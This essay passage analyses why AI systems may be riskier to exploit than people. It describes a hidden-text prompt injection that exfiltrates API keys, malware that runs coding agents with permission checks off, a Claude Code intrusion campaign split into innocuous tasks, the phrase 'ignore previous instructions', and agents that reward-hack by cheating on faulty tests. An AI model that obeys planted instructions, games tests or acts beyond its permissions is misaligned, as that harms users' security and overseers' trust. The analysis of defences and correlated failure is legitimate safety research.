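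The cyclic attack is a partial class break. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* includes a short recipe for it that anyone can read, and a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili seems to have used the attack to beat several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones. But following the recipe takes good basic Go skills, so most people couldn't use it without a computer.

Attacks on AI agents, systems that can take actions such as opening files or sending messages, often require less skill to repeat. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a demonstration of prompt injection by the researcher Michael Bargury. He hid a 300-word instruction, in white text at the smallest font size, in a document that looked like a company's policy on meetings. When a victim who has the document in Google Drive asks ChatGPT to summarize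 a meeting, ChatGPT reads the hidden text, which says there has been a mistake and the user is really a developer racing to meet a deadline. ChatGPT then searches the victim's files for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and adds them to the web address of an image. When ChatGPT loads the image, the keys go to the attacker's server.

An attacker could share the same document with a thousand people for almost nothing. Schneier concluded that no AI agent was secure against such attacks. A commenter on the post pointed to Google's approach, which combines partial defences such as filtering suspicious text and addresses and asking the user to confirm. Layers like these could reduce $p$ a lot, but the underlying weakness would remain, because a language model reads its instructions and its material through the same channel.

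Criminals reused a prompt against real agents in the same month as Bargury's demonstration. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a developer installed one, a script looked for AI coding agents on the computer, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started them with their permission checks off and gave them a prepared prompt telling them to search for files such as cryptocurrency wallets. The security company Wiz found more than a thousand valid GitHub access tokens among the stolen data.

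The script collected the GitHub tokens without the agents' help, and the attackers already had a program running on each computer before any agent got involved. But the agents did the part of the job that would otherwise have needed a person or a more complicated program. The attackers wrote only a few slightly different versions of the prompt, whereas persuading a thousand human assistants to search their employers' files would have taken a separate conversation with each one.

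### Cheap attacks on people

That last comparison is weaker than it was a few years ago, because AI can now hold the thousand conversations. The $500 con example depends on a person having to do the work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, including Schneier, measured how much of that work an AI system could take over. Their system searched the internet for information about 101 participants and wrote each of them a personal email containing a link.

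| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody in particular (a generic phishing email) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI system | 54% |
| AI system with a human checking its work | 56% |

The human experts needed about half an hour per email, and the AI system with a human checker needed less than three minutes. At a wage of $30 an hour, this cuts the labour cost per email from about $15 to less than $1.50, and a fully automated email costs even less.

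These were volunteers in a study, and a click is only the first step of most frauds. But the attacker no longer needs a high success rate. If an attempt costs $1.50 and a success brings in $5,000, the attacker profits if more than 0.03% of attempts succeed. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the attacker makes an average of $3.50 per email. The success of manipulative chatbots suggests that the later conversation can be automated too.

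A low cost per attempt no longer reliably distinguishes attacks on AI systems from attacks on people, at least for frauds that work through text. An organization could reasonably replace its staff with AI agents because staff fall for phishing. Keeping staff because con artists are slow and expensive relies on an outdated assumption.

Exploiting a model still differs from exploiting people in two ways. First, an exploit that works on a frozen model has a stable success rate, so an attacker can measure that rate in private and then use the exploit with confidence, whereas each new human target is a partly new problem. Second, the low-cost attacks on people exploit their general trust and attention, not their expertise. An automated email may get a radiologist's password, but nobody has found a $1 trick that makes radiologists misread scans on demand. Some attacks on AI systems do work against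 what the systems are best at, as with KataGo at Go.

### Failures per hour

People often add that AI systems work so fast that their mistakes are on a different scale. The expected number of failures before someone steps in is

$$\text{failures} = \text{cases per hour} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{hours until detection}$$

The speed of a single AI system is no reason for concern by itself, because the fair comparison is with all the people it replaces. A system that handles 60,000 insurance claims an hour and wrongly pays one in a thousand would make 60 bad payments an hour. So would 10,000 employees who each handle six claims an hour with the same error rate. If the problem takes a day to notice, the expected total is 1,440 bad payments in both cases.

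The calculation changes when an attacker reuses an exploit. Suppose 600 of the 60,000 claims each hour are fraudulent and use a trick that works 90% of the time on the AI system and 10% of the time on people.

| Target | Relevant claims per hour | Failure rate | Hours until detection | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system, ordinary errors | 60,000 | 0.1% | 24 | 1,440 |
| 10,000 people, ordinary errors | 60,000 | 0.1% | 24 | 1,440 |
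| AI system, reused exploit | 600 | 90% | 24 | 12,960 |
| 10,000 people, same trick | 600 | 10% | 24 | 1,440 |
| AI system, reused exploit noticed quickly | 600 | 90% | 1 | 540 |

The figures are invented, but they show which quantities matter. The exploit multiplies the failures by nine because its success rate is nine times as high. Detecting it in an hour instead of a day divides them by 24, which leaves the AI system with fewer failures than the people, even though it is much easier to fool. An insurer that monitored its staff as closely would get the same benefit and have only 60 failures.

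Speed also helps the attacker in the break-even example. At 600 attempts an hour, even an exploit that succeeds only one time in ten earns back its $100,000 discovery cost in about 20 minutes. An operator who reviews a sample of cases every morning would be much too late to prevent this.

A good exploit can be hard to detect because the system itself shows no sign of trouble. For example, an alarm based on KataGo's own estimate of its winning chances would usually go off too late to save the game. In Bargury's demonstration, the user sees only an innocent-looking document and a request that ChatGPT did not fulfil. An attacker who targets people, by contrast, risks being reported by any staff who see through the trick.

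Once an exploit is detected, an operator can stop it without waiting for a repair. KataGo took months to learn to defend against the original cyclic adversary, but the operator of a Go server could have taken the program offline the same day. The calculation above should therefore count time only until somebody blocks the exploit or sends the cases elsewhere. This is easier for a company that can do without the system for a while than for one that has already let its 10,000 claims handlers go.

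A case from September 2025 had all of these elements. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group pretended to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, and broke the work into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, at times making several requests per second, and the group got into a small number of the targets. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days investigating its extent and banned accounts as it found them.

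A human security contractor might well have believed this story the first time. By the tenth organization, the contractor would probably have wondered why no client ever got in touch, but Claude could start each task without knowing about the others.

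## When identical copies fail together

The group that attacked about thirty organizations through Claude Code had to find only one false story that Claude would believe. If it had needed thirty human contractors, some would probably have believed the story and others would have refused or reported it, even if the contractors were just as gullible on average. Identical copies of an AI system are prone to correlated failure, in which several people or systems fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. This can make AI systems riskier than people even when both fail equally often.

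### Why the average is not enough

Suppose that $n$ decision-makers each fail on a given day with probability $p$. Score a failure as 1 and a success as 0, so that each score has variance $p(1-p)$. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, each pair has covariance $rp(1-p)$. The variance of the total is the sum of the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, counting each pair twice:

$$\text{Var} = np(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p) = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

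With $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 1\%$, the expected total is 10 failures a day at any level of correlation, but the spread around that total depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of daily failures | Average harm, if harm is the square of the number of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 1,099 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 5,055 |
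| 1 (identical) | 99 | 10,000 |

On most days, between 4 and 16 out of 1,000 independent decision-makers fail. With 1,000 identical copies, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all of them fail on the remaining day.

If each failure costs $1,000 to fix, the average cost is $10,000 a day in every row, and correlation matters only to someone who prefers predictable costs. But harm often grows faster than the number of failures. A group of hospitals can recheck ten misread scans in an afternoon, but rechecking a thousand would take staff away from other patients for days. The last column of the table uses a simple case in which harm is the square of the number of failures, so twice as many failures do four times as much harm. The average harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean, so identical copies do about 91 times as much harm as independent decision-makers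 with the same failure rate.

Correlation can also help when one failure does nearly all the damage, as when all 1,000 decision-makers guard the same secret. If the guards are independent, at least one will fail on more than 99.9% of days, compared with 1% of days if they are identical copies. The same applies to the vacation policy email that 31% of hospital staff clicked. Ten employees who decide independently would give the attacker at least one click 97% of the time, while ten copies with the same click rate that always act alike would do so only 31% of the time.

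These calculations are based on bad days happening by chance. But an adversary who knows which input makes the copies fail can choose when to use it, and can use it on every copy.

### Losing the backup

Organizations often guard against individual mistakes by asking several reviewers and following the majority. Suppose a certain kind of trick fools each of three reviewers 10% of the time. If they err independently, the chance that it fools at least two is

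$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

If the reviewers are copies that always fail together, the trick fools the majority 10% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. For partly correlated reviewers, this rate depends on more than the pairwise correlation. In the simplest model, all three make a single shared decision with probability $r$ and otherwise decide independently. At $r = 0.5$, the trick fools the majority 6.4% of the time, so half the benefit of independent reviewers is lost.

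An operator can easily see that three copies of one model are poor backup for one another, but will find it harder to tell how much better three different models would be.

### Go programs that share KataGo's flaw

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, but Wang and colleagues also tested it on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's moves and so kept getting these opponents' moves wrong. Both rates are far below its 97% against KataGo. But a member of the team pointed out in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among roughly the best 250 players, whereas this adversary loses to novices.

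The low rates probably reflect the adversary's aim more than the other programs' resistance. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand when it was searching 100,000 positions per move, and other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. David Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three misjudged the positions badly.

According to Wu, KataGo makes its mistake because partial counts of a group's empty points keep circulating around a ring. The same explanation would apply to these programs. If Wu is right, separate teams reproduced the flaw without sharing code, because they chose the same type of network and trained it by self-play. The post's author doubted that this fully explained the mistake, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group shares empty points with the stones it surrounds. Wu replied that those problems contain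 no large ring.

Some evidence from inside the network also fits Wu's explanation. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which decided whether the ring was complete. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This doesn't show that those channels count empty points. The vision transformer's losses suggest that self-play may matter more than the type of network.

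Versions of the same network don't always share a weakness, however. The attack on the final KataGo network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

### Correlated mistakes among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and other shared features.

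Random picking is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Accuracy creates another problem. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form

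$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The measure is 0 for independent models and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

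The pattern seems to hold for recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, six percentage points better than a single judge. The actual majority was right 93.3% of the time, an improvement of only about one point.

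Some of this correlation may come from wrong official answers in the test, because every good judge will seem to make the same mistake on those questions. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the official answers and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they used weaker models, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong official answers matter less.

The bracket in the variance formula also shows how many independent votes a panel is worth:

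$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As the panel grows, the number of independent votes it is worth approaches but never exceeds $1/r$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation $r$ of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, and even a huge panel with that correlation would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while Kohli estimated that independent errors would produce fewer than one such item.

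### Attacks that carry over

Ordinary mistakes are only indirect evidence about attacks, but researchers have also measured transfer, which is how often an attack developed against one system succeeds on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a report on a 2025 competition, found similar patterns of vulnerability in models from the same developer. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), researchers reran 2,679 successful prompt injections from another competition on 15 models. Only 44 of these had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, but those 44 had success rates ranging from 44% to 81% on the other models.

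Attacks that work on a robust model transfer to other models more often than attacks that work on a weaker one. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that had hijacked GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that had hijacked the less robust DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. This suggests that an attack that beats a robust model often transfers because it is strong, and that the models need not share a particular flaw. Either way, a weaker model adds little protection as a second reviewer if the attacker has found something that fools the stronger one.

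### Monoculture without an attacker

Farmers who all plant the same crop variety can lose everything to a single disease. Computer security researchers have long applied this idea, called monoculture, to networks of identical machines, and economists now apply it to decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

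In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both. In a small example of this kind, one of three candidates is outstanding, and the other two are worth nothing to either firm. A firm's staff rank the outstanding candidate first half the time and otherwise produce a random ranking. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time and otherwise produces a random ranking. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

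| The firm uses | The other firm uses its staff | The other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its staff | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| The algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it and each has a 45.0% chance. Each would have had a 45.8% chance if both had kept relying on their staff. When the firm that hires first overlooks the best candidate, an independent second ranking could correct the mistake, but a second firm using the same algorithm has to pick from the same faulty list.

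The loss in this example is less than one percentage point, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and language models and got mixed results. Firms hired the best candidates when each used one of the latest models, even though those models make similar mistakes. They did worse when they all used the same model, but the applicants who found jobs liked those jobs better, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

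But some applicants got no interviews. If 20 firms each interview a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3% of applicants get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to select its quarter, about 20% got none, though some of those may have been poor candidates for any firm. The simulation had no adversary, but the correlation between the models' choices would help one. An applicant who found wording that led several models to select them for no good reason could get interviews across the market.

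### Agents that copy a cheat

AI systems can also fail together by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Cheating spread from agent to agent without an outside attacker trying to exploit them for gain, although Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could see a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record (34%) still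 cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

The same experiments show that copies don't have to fail together. Agents with identical parameters cheated rarely or nearly always, depending on what they had just read. All 3,055 network agents followed the rule on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that people also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it, so this kind of spread does not by itself distinguish AI systems from people.

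Something similar happened in a swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true. A shared library automatically stored every proof that the checker accepted, so other agents found the fake proofs when they looked there for good techniques, though most of the swarm still didn't cheat.

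In real incidents, it is hard to tell whether agents copied bad behavior from each other or already shared a tendency toward it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that exchanged exploits on a message board. The agents probably would not have discovered the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have spread methods of cheating more than the willingness to cheat.

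### People are not independent either

The contrast between 3 and 99 in the first table makes people look better than they are, because it rests on the assumption that their errors are unrelated. Twenty of 24 radiologists missed the same gorilla. Grandmasters who had studied much the same chess lost one after another to the Leela odds bots, which had trained against an imitation of strong players in general. Investors follow fashions, and doctors who used the same textbook may all learn the same mistake.

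The hospital phishing tests allow a rough estimate. If people decide independently once they have received a particular email, the correlation between them comes entirely from differences between emails:

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}$$

where $q$ is the click rate for each email and $p$ is its average. Suppose an attacker sends the vacation email (30.8%) and the Outlook email (1.8%) equally often. Then $p$ is 16.3%, the variance of $q$ is 0.021, and $r$ is about 0.15. By the formula for effective votes, a thousand employees with that correlation are worth only six or seven independent people.

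If human errors have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation in the example with 1,000 decision-makers is 32. The standard deviation for identical copies is about three times that, compared with about thirty times if human errors are independent.

Direct comparisons provide weak evidence that people are more independent than language models. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, Kohli simulated these panels from pooled answers and did not follow individuals. The answer treated as correct was also whichever one most of 100 people had given, so a mistake shared by most people would be counted as correct instead of as a correlated error.

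*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier work that put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. So two cautious forecasters who almost always answer close to 50% have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they reason differently. Comparing the models with people therefore requires the same measure on the same questions.

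Spiro also found that the models tended to be biased on the same topics as human forecasters were before ChatGPT appeared. With only five topics, this is suggestive at best. If it holds up, a person checking an AI system would be less independent of it than they seem, because the system would have learned some of its mistakes from people.

### Can copies be made to differ?

Real copies rarely receive exactly the same input, and most language models choose their words partly at random. The formula used for the phishing emails also shows how much this randomness can lower the correlation between copies' failures. If a model always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, that correlation is 1. If it fails half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest, its average failure rate is still 1%, but the correlation falls to about 0.5.

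Voting helps least against a good exploit. If a trick works 90% of the time on each copy, and its failures are independent, a majority of three copies will fall for it 97.2% of the time. Voting weakens the defence here because it makes the answer each copy is more likely to give even more likely to be the final one.

Mixing models is more promising, but using models from different companies is not enough. Hossain and colleagues tested two judges that were trained from the same small model and differed only in the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the correlation among the leading models of three rival companies was 0.56. When Kohli made the nine models' answers more random and reworded their instructions, the panel was still worth 2.2 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

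Combining strong and weak models worked better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups, and adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its value from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each did better alone, at 93.3%, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy for independence. Weaker models are also the ones that tend to fall for attacks developed against stronger ones.

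### What to measure

A fair comparison of human and AI correlation would give the same cases to individual people and individual AI systems, and record who failed on each. The correct answers would have to come from a source other than a majority of either group, such as a biopsy for a medical scan or the rules of Go for a captured ring. The measure should correct for accuracy, as Goel and colleagues' does. It should also count how often three or more fail on the same case, because pairwise figures don't determine how a majority will vote.

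The groups should resemble the ones that would do the work. A hospital choosing between twenty radiologists and one model needs to know how correlated those radiologists' errors are, since they may have trained together, and how correlated the model's errors are across scans. If it plans to have radiologists check the model, it also needs to know how often they miss what the model misses.

The most useful figure for exploits is how often they transfer from one target to another. To measure this, researchers would develop an attack against one target, then try it on others that had not encountered it. They already do this with language models, and they could do it with people in chess. The Leela developers could tune a bot against an imitation of one grandmaster, then count how many other grandmasters lose to the same traps.

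## The checks that surround human experts

A grandmaster who falls for one of Leela's traps gets no help, because the rules forbid anyone to point it out. Experts in most other jobs work with people who can correct their mistakes. A radiologist's report goes to a doctor who has examined the patient, and an accountant may need a colleague's signature to make a large payment. According to the reply from error correction, a fooled expert therefore does less harm than an equally fooled AI system, which may have nobody checking its work.

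### Why the cash drawer stays shut

In January 2026, Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan made a version of this reply in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a meal, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the money in the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but requests of this form have worked on chatbots.

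Schneier and Raghavan say a restaurant worker has three kinds of defence. Instinct and habit give people a quick sense of what is normal, who is behaving suspiciously and which mistakes they could never undo. People also learn from dealing with one another, because they remember who treated them well or cheated them and feel grateful or angry accordingly. The restaurant adds procedures, such as rules about which requests need a manager's approval. A person who senses that something is wrong also usually stops to reconsider, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex.

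Schneier and Raghavan argue that a language model has little of this. It receives its operator's rules and the customer's words as one stream of text, and it doesn't learn about people through repeated dealings with them. Developers have also trained it to give an answer and to please, and it makes decisions that a worker would take to the boss. They conclude that current models are far more gullible than people.

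Their example probably makes the gap look wider than it is. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that blunt instructions work less well on newer models, so attackers have moved towards social engineering. One attack email from 2025 refers to last Thursday's meeting about a restructuring and lists a few chores. It then says the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, this worked on ChatGPT half the time. A busy human assistant might well have sent the details too.

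Schneier and Raghavan also don't measure how well people resist manipulation. They say someone posing as the head of security would have only a slim chance of getting the money, but nearly a third of hospital staff clicked a link about a made-up change to the vacation policy.

### The caller who posed as a police officer

Schneier and Raghavan mention an awkward case themselves. Between 1994 and 2004 a man phoned American fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching their staff. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's alone, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals' judgment in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009).

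On April 9, 2004, he told an assistant manager in Mount Washington, Kentucky, that one of her employees had stolen a purse. She brought an 18-year-old employee to the office, searched her as the caller directed and took away her clothes. Over more than three hours, the assistant manager put three other people on the phone or in charge of the employee:

1. A cook spoke to the caller, told the assistant manager in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work.
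2. The assistant manager's fiancé, who did not work there, followed the caller's instructions for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the employee.
3. A maintenance worker spoke to the caller and, together with several colleagues, concluded that the call was a fraud.

The expert witnesses agreed that people have a strong instinct to obey apparent authority, and here that instinct helped the caller. The cook did stop and refuse, but he told only the person the caller had already deceived, so his refusal delayed the caller by a few minutes. A pause protects an organization only if the person who pauses reaches someone who can stop what is happening.

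The procedures failed too, though the two sides disagree about how. The company's legal department had documented the earlier calls. The court held that the evidence supported findings that management had consciously decided not to train or warn restaurant staff, and that a proper warning would have prevented the hoax from succeeding again. In a statement that ABC News published as *McDonald's Response*, the company says it gave managers guidance about hoax calls on several occasions before the 2004 incident, and that its manual forbids staff to search anyone under any circumstances. If so, either the guidance did not reach this assistant manager or she did not apply it when the caller posed as a police officer.

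This exploit used the same story each time and succeeded more than thirty times over ten years. On the court's account, the trick was new to each restaurant, although the company had known about it for years. The company could remember earlier attacks, which a frozen model cannot do, but it did not use that knowledge.

In this case, a single claim of authority got past several defences at once, so having several defences doesn't reliably protect people better than having one. The case doesn't show that restaurant managers are easy to fool, because the judgment counts the successful calls and leaves out those where the manager hung up. The success rate could be low.

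### How an institution catches a fooled expert

Organizations have other ways to catch mistakes, and most of them don't depend on the expert noticing anything.

| Check | How it helps | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second signature | The fraudster has to convince another person | Payments just below the limit |
| Second opinion | Another expert examines the same case | Cases that mislead most experts |
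| Appeal | Someone who lost out can ask for a new decision | Frauds, because the winner won't complain |
| Incident report | One victim's experience warns others | Frauds that nobody notices |
| Licence | A board can bar someone who keeps failing | The first few failures |
| Liability | An employer who must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it | Harm that nobody can trace |
| Punishment | Prison stops one fraudster and may deter others | Fraudsters whom nobody identifies |

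Appeals are much better at correcting ordinary mistakes than at correcting the results of successful attacks. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim will hear from an angry customer, but nobody complains when it pays a false claim, so it needs an audit to find out.

Liability can give a company a reason to guard against attackers it will never catch. In the McDonald's case, the jury awarded about $6.1 million to the employee and $1.1 million to the assistant manager, who had also sued, though the appeal court reduced the assistant manager's share. The jury put half the blame on the unknown caller, but McDonald's had to pay the full damages. Punishment was less effective, because although the fiancé went to prison, the only man charged with making the call was acquitted.

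Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. The number of accidents this has prevented is hard to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

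### What a second reader catches

The effect of a second opinion is easier to measure. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist didn't know what the first had decided. The first radiologist's recalls for further tests found 616 cancers, and the second's additional recalls found 82 more, an increase of 13.3%.

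Besides finding the extra cancers, the second radiologist recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, or about 6.5 for each extra cancer. The first radiologist recalled about 3.8 such women for each cancer found. A second check for fraud would similarly delay some honest payments.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* followed 28,636 women and also counted cancers that screening had missed. Single reading found 137 cancers, or 87.8% of the total, and double reading found 148, or 94.8%. These percentages imply 156 cancers in total, so the first reader missed 19. Double reading caught 11 of those and missed the other 8.

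That means the second check missed 42% of the cancers that got past the first. If a second reader of the same ability had made independent mistakes, the figure would have been about 12%. The numbers are small, and some correct suspicions may have been dropped when the two readers settled their disagreements. But the most likely explanation is that a cancer one radiologist overlooks is often hard for any radiologist to see.

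Many cancers go undetected even with two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of only about 70% in the German double-reading programme between 2011 and 2016. Some of these undetected cancers probably grew between appointments, so no number of readers could have found them.

None of these scans came from an adversary. A fraudster who can choose the case will look for one that misleads both readers, so a second opinion probably helps no more against attacks than it did with these scans.

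### Three checks in a row

Suppose a trick fools an expert 10% of the time. A reviewer then misses 20% of those cases, and a later audit misses 10% of what remains. The share of attacks that get through is

$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.002$$

or 0.2%. None of the three checks is very good, but together they stop 998 attacks in 1,000.

This calculation assumes that each later check does equally well on whatever reaches it. That can fail. Maurer's swindlers controlled everything their target saw, so a cautious friend who looked at the same evidence would probably have approved the bet. Suppose 1% of attacks are good enough to defeat every layer. The total becomes

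$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.002 \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2%, six times as much. Most of the failures now come from that 1%. If training halves the expert's error rate, the total falls only from 1.2% to 1.1%. If the organization halves the share of attacks that beat everything, it falls to 0.7%. The most valuable extra check is therefore one that relies on different evidence. The assistant manager in Kentucky could have hung up and rung the local police station on its published number.

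The same calculation shows how much of an apparent gap between people and AI systems can come from the checks. The table uses the earlier example of a reused exploit that works on a model 90% of the time.

| First decision | Later checks | Attacks that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert, fooled 10% of the time | None | 10% |
| Expert, fooled 10% of the time | Reviewer and audit | 0.2% |
| Expert, fooled 10% of the time | Reviewer and audit, but 1% of attacks beat everything | 1.2% |
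| Model, fooled 90% of the time | None | 90% |
| Model, fooled 90% of the time | Reviewer and audit | 1.8% |
| Model, fooled 90% of the time | Reviewer and audit, but 1% of attacks beat everything | 2.8% |

A model on its own lets through 450 times as many attacks as an expert with two layers of checks. A factor of nine comes from the model being easier to fool, and a factor of 50 comes from its lack of checks. With the same checks, the model lets through fewer attacks than an expert working alone. If 1% of attacks get past the expert, the model and all the checks, an organization using the model is only a little over twice as exposed as one using the expert with the same checks.

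These figures depend on the assumption that the reviewer is equally good in both cases. That assumption would be badly wrong if the reviewer were another copy of the model.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Developers could add some of what Schneier and Raghavan find missing in AI systems. They describe overconfidence and eagerness to please as results of training choices, and the lack of an interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency. They think resistance to prompt injection is harder and requires fundamental advances in AI science. For the restaurant, they advise training the agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager, which is an ordinary workplace procedure.

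OpenAI's post likewise assumes that some attacks will succeed. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie or make threats, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a human in its position would have.

An attack in this scheme needs what security engineers call a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email it will read. The sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link. A useful agent can hardly avoid reading strangers' text, so OpenAI concentrates on the sink. Its Safe Url system is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it obtained during the conversation. The system then either shows the user the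 information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Bargury's hidden instructions used this kind of route, making ChatGPT put stolen keys into the address of an image.

A cap on payments reduces an attacker's profit even if the model remains just as easy to fool. In the earlier break-even example, the attacker needed 201 attempts to recover the cost of finding the exploit. If the operator caps each payment at $50 instead of $5,000, the average profit per attempt falls from $499 to $4. The attacker then needs 25,000 attempts to break even, which gives the operator far more time to notice the attack.

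Software can also enforce such limits more strictly than people following a manual can. A persuasive caller can get an assistant manager to break a rule against searching staff, but a payment system with a $50 limit will reject a $51 payment whatever reason is given. This protection fails if the attacker can turn the limits off, as the people behind the malicious versions of Nx did when they started their victims' coding agents with permission checks disabled.

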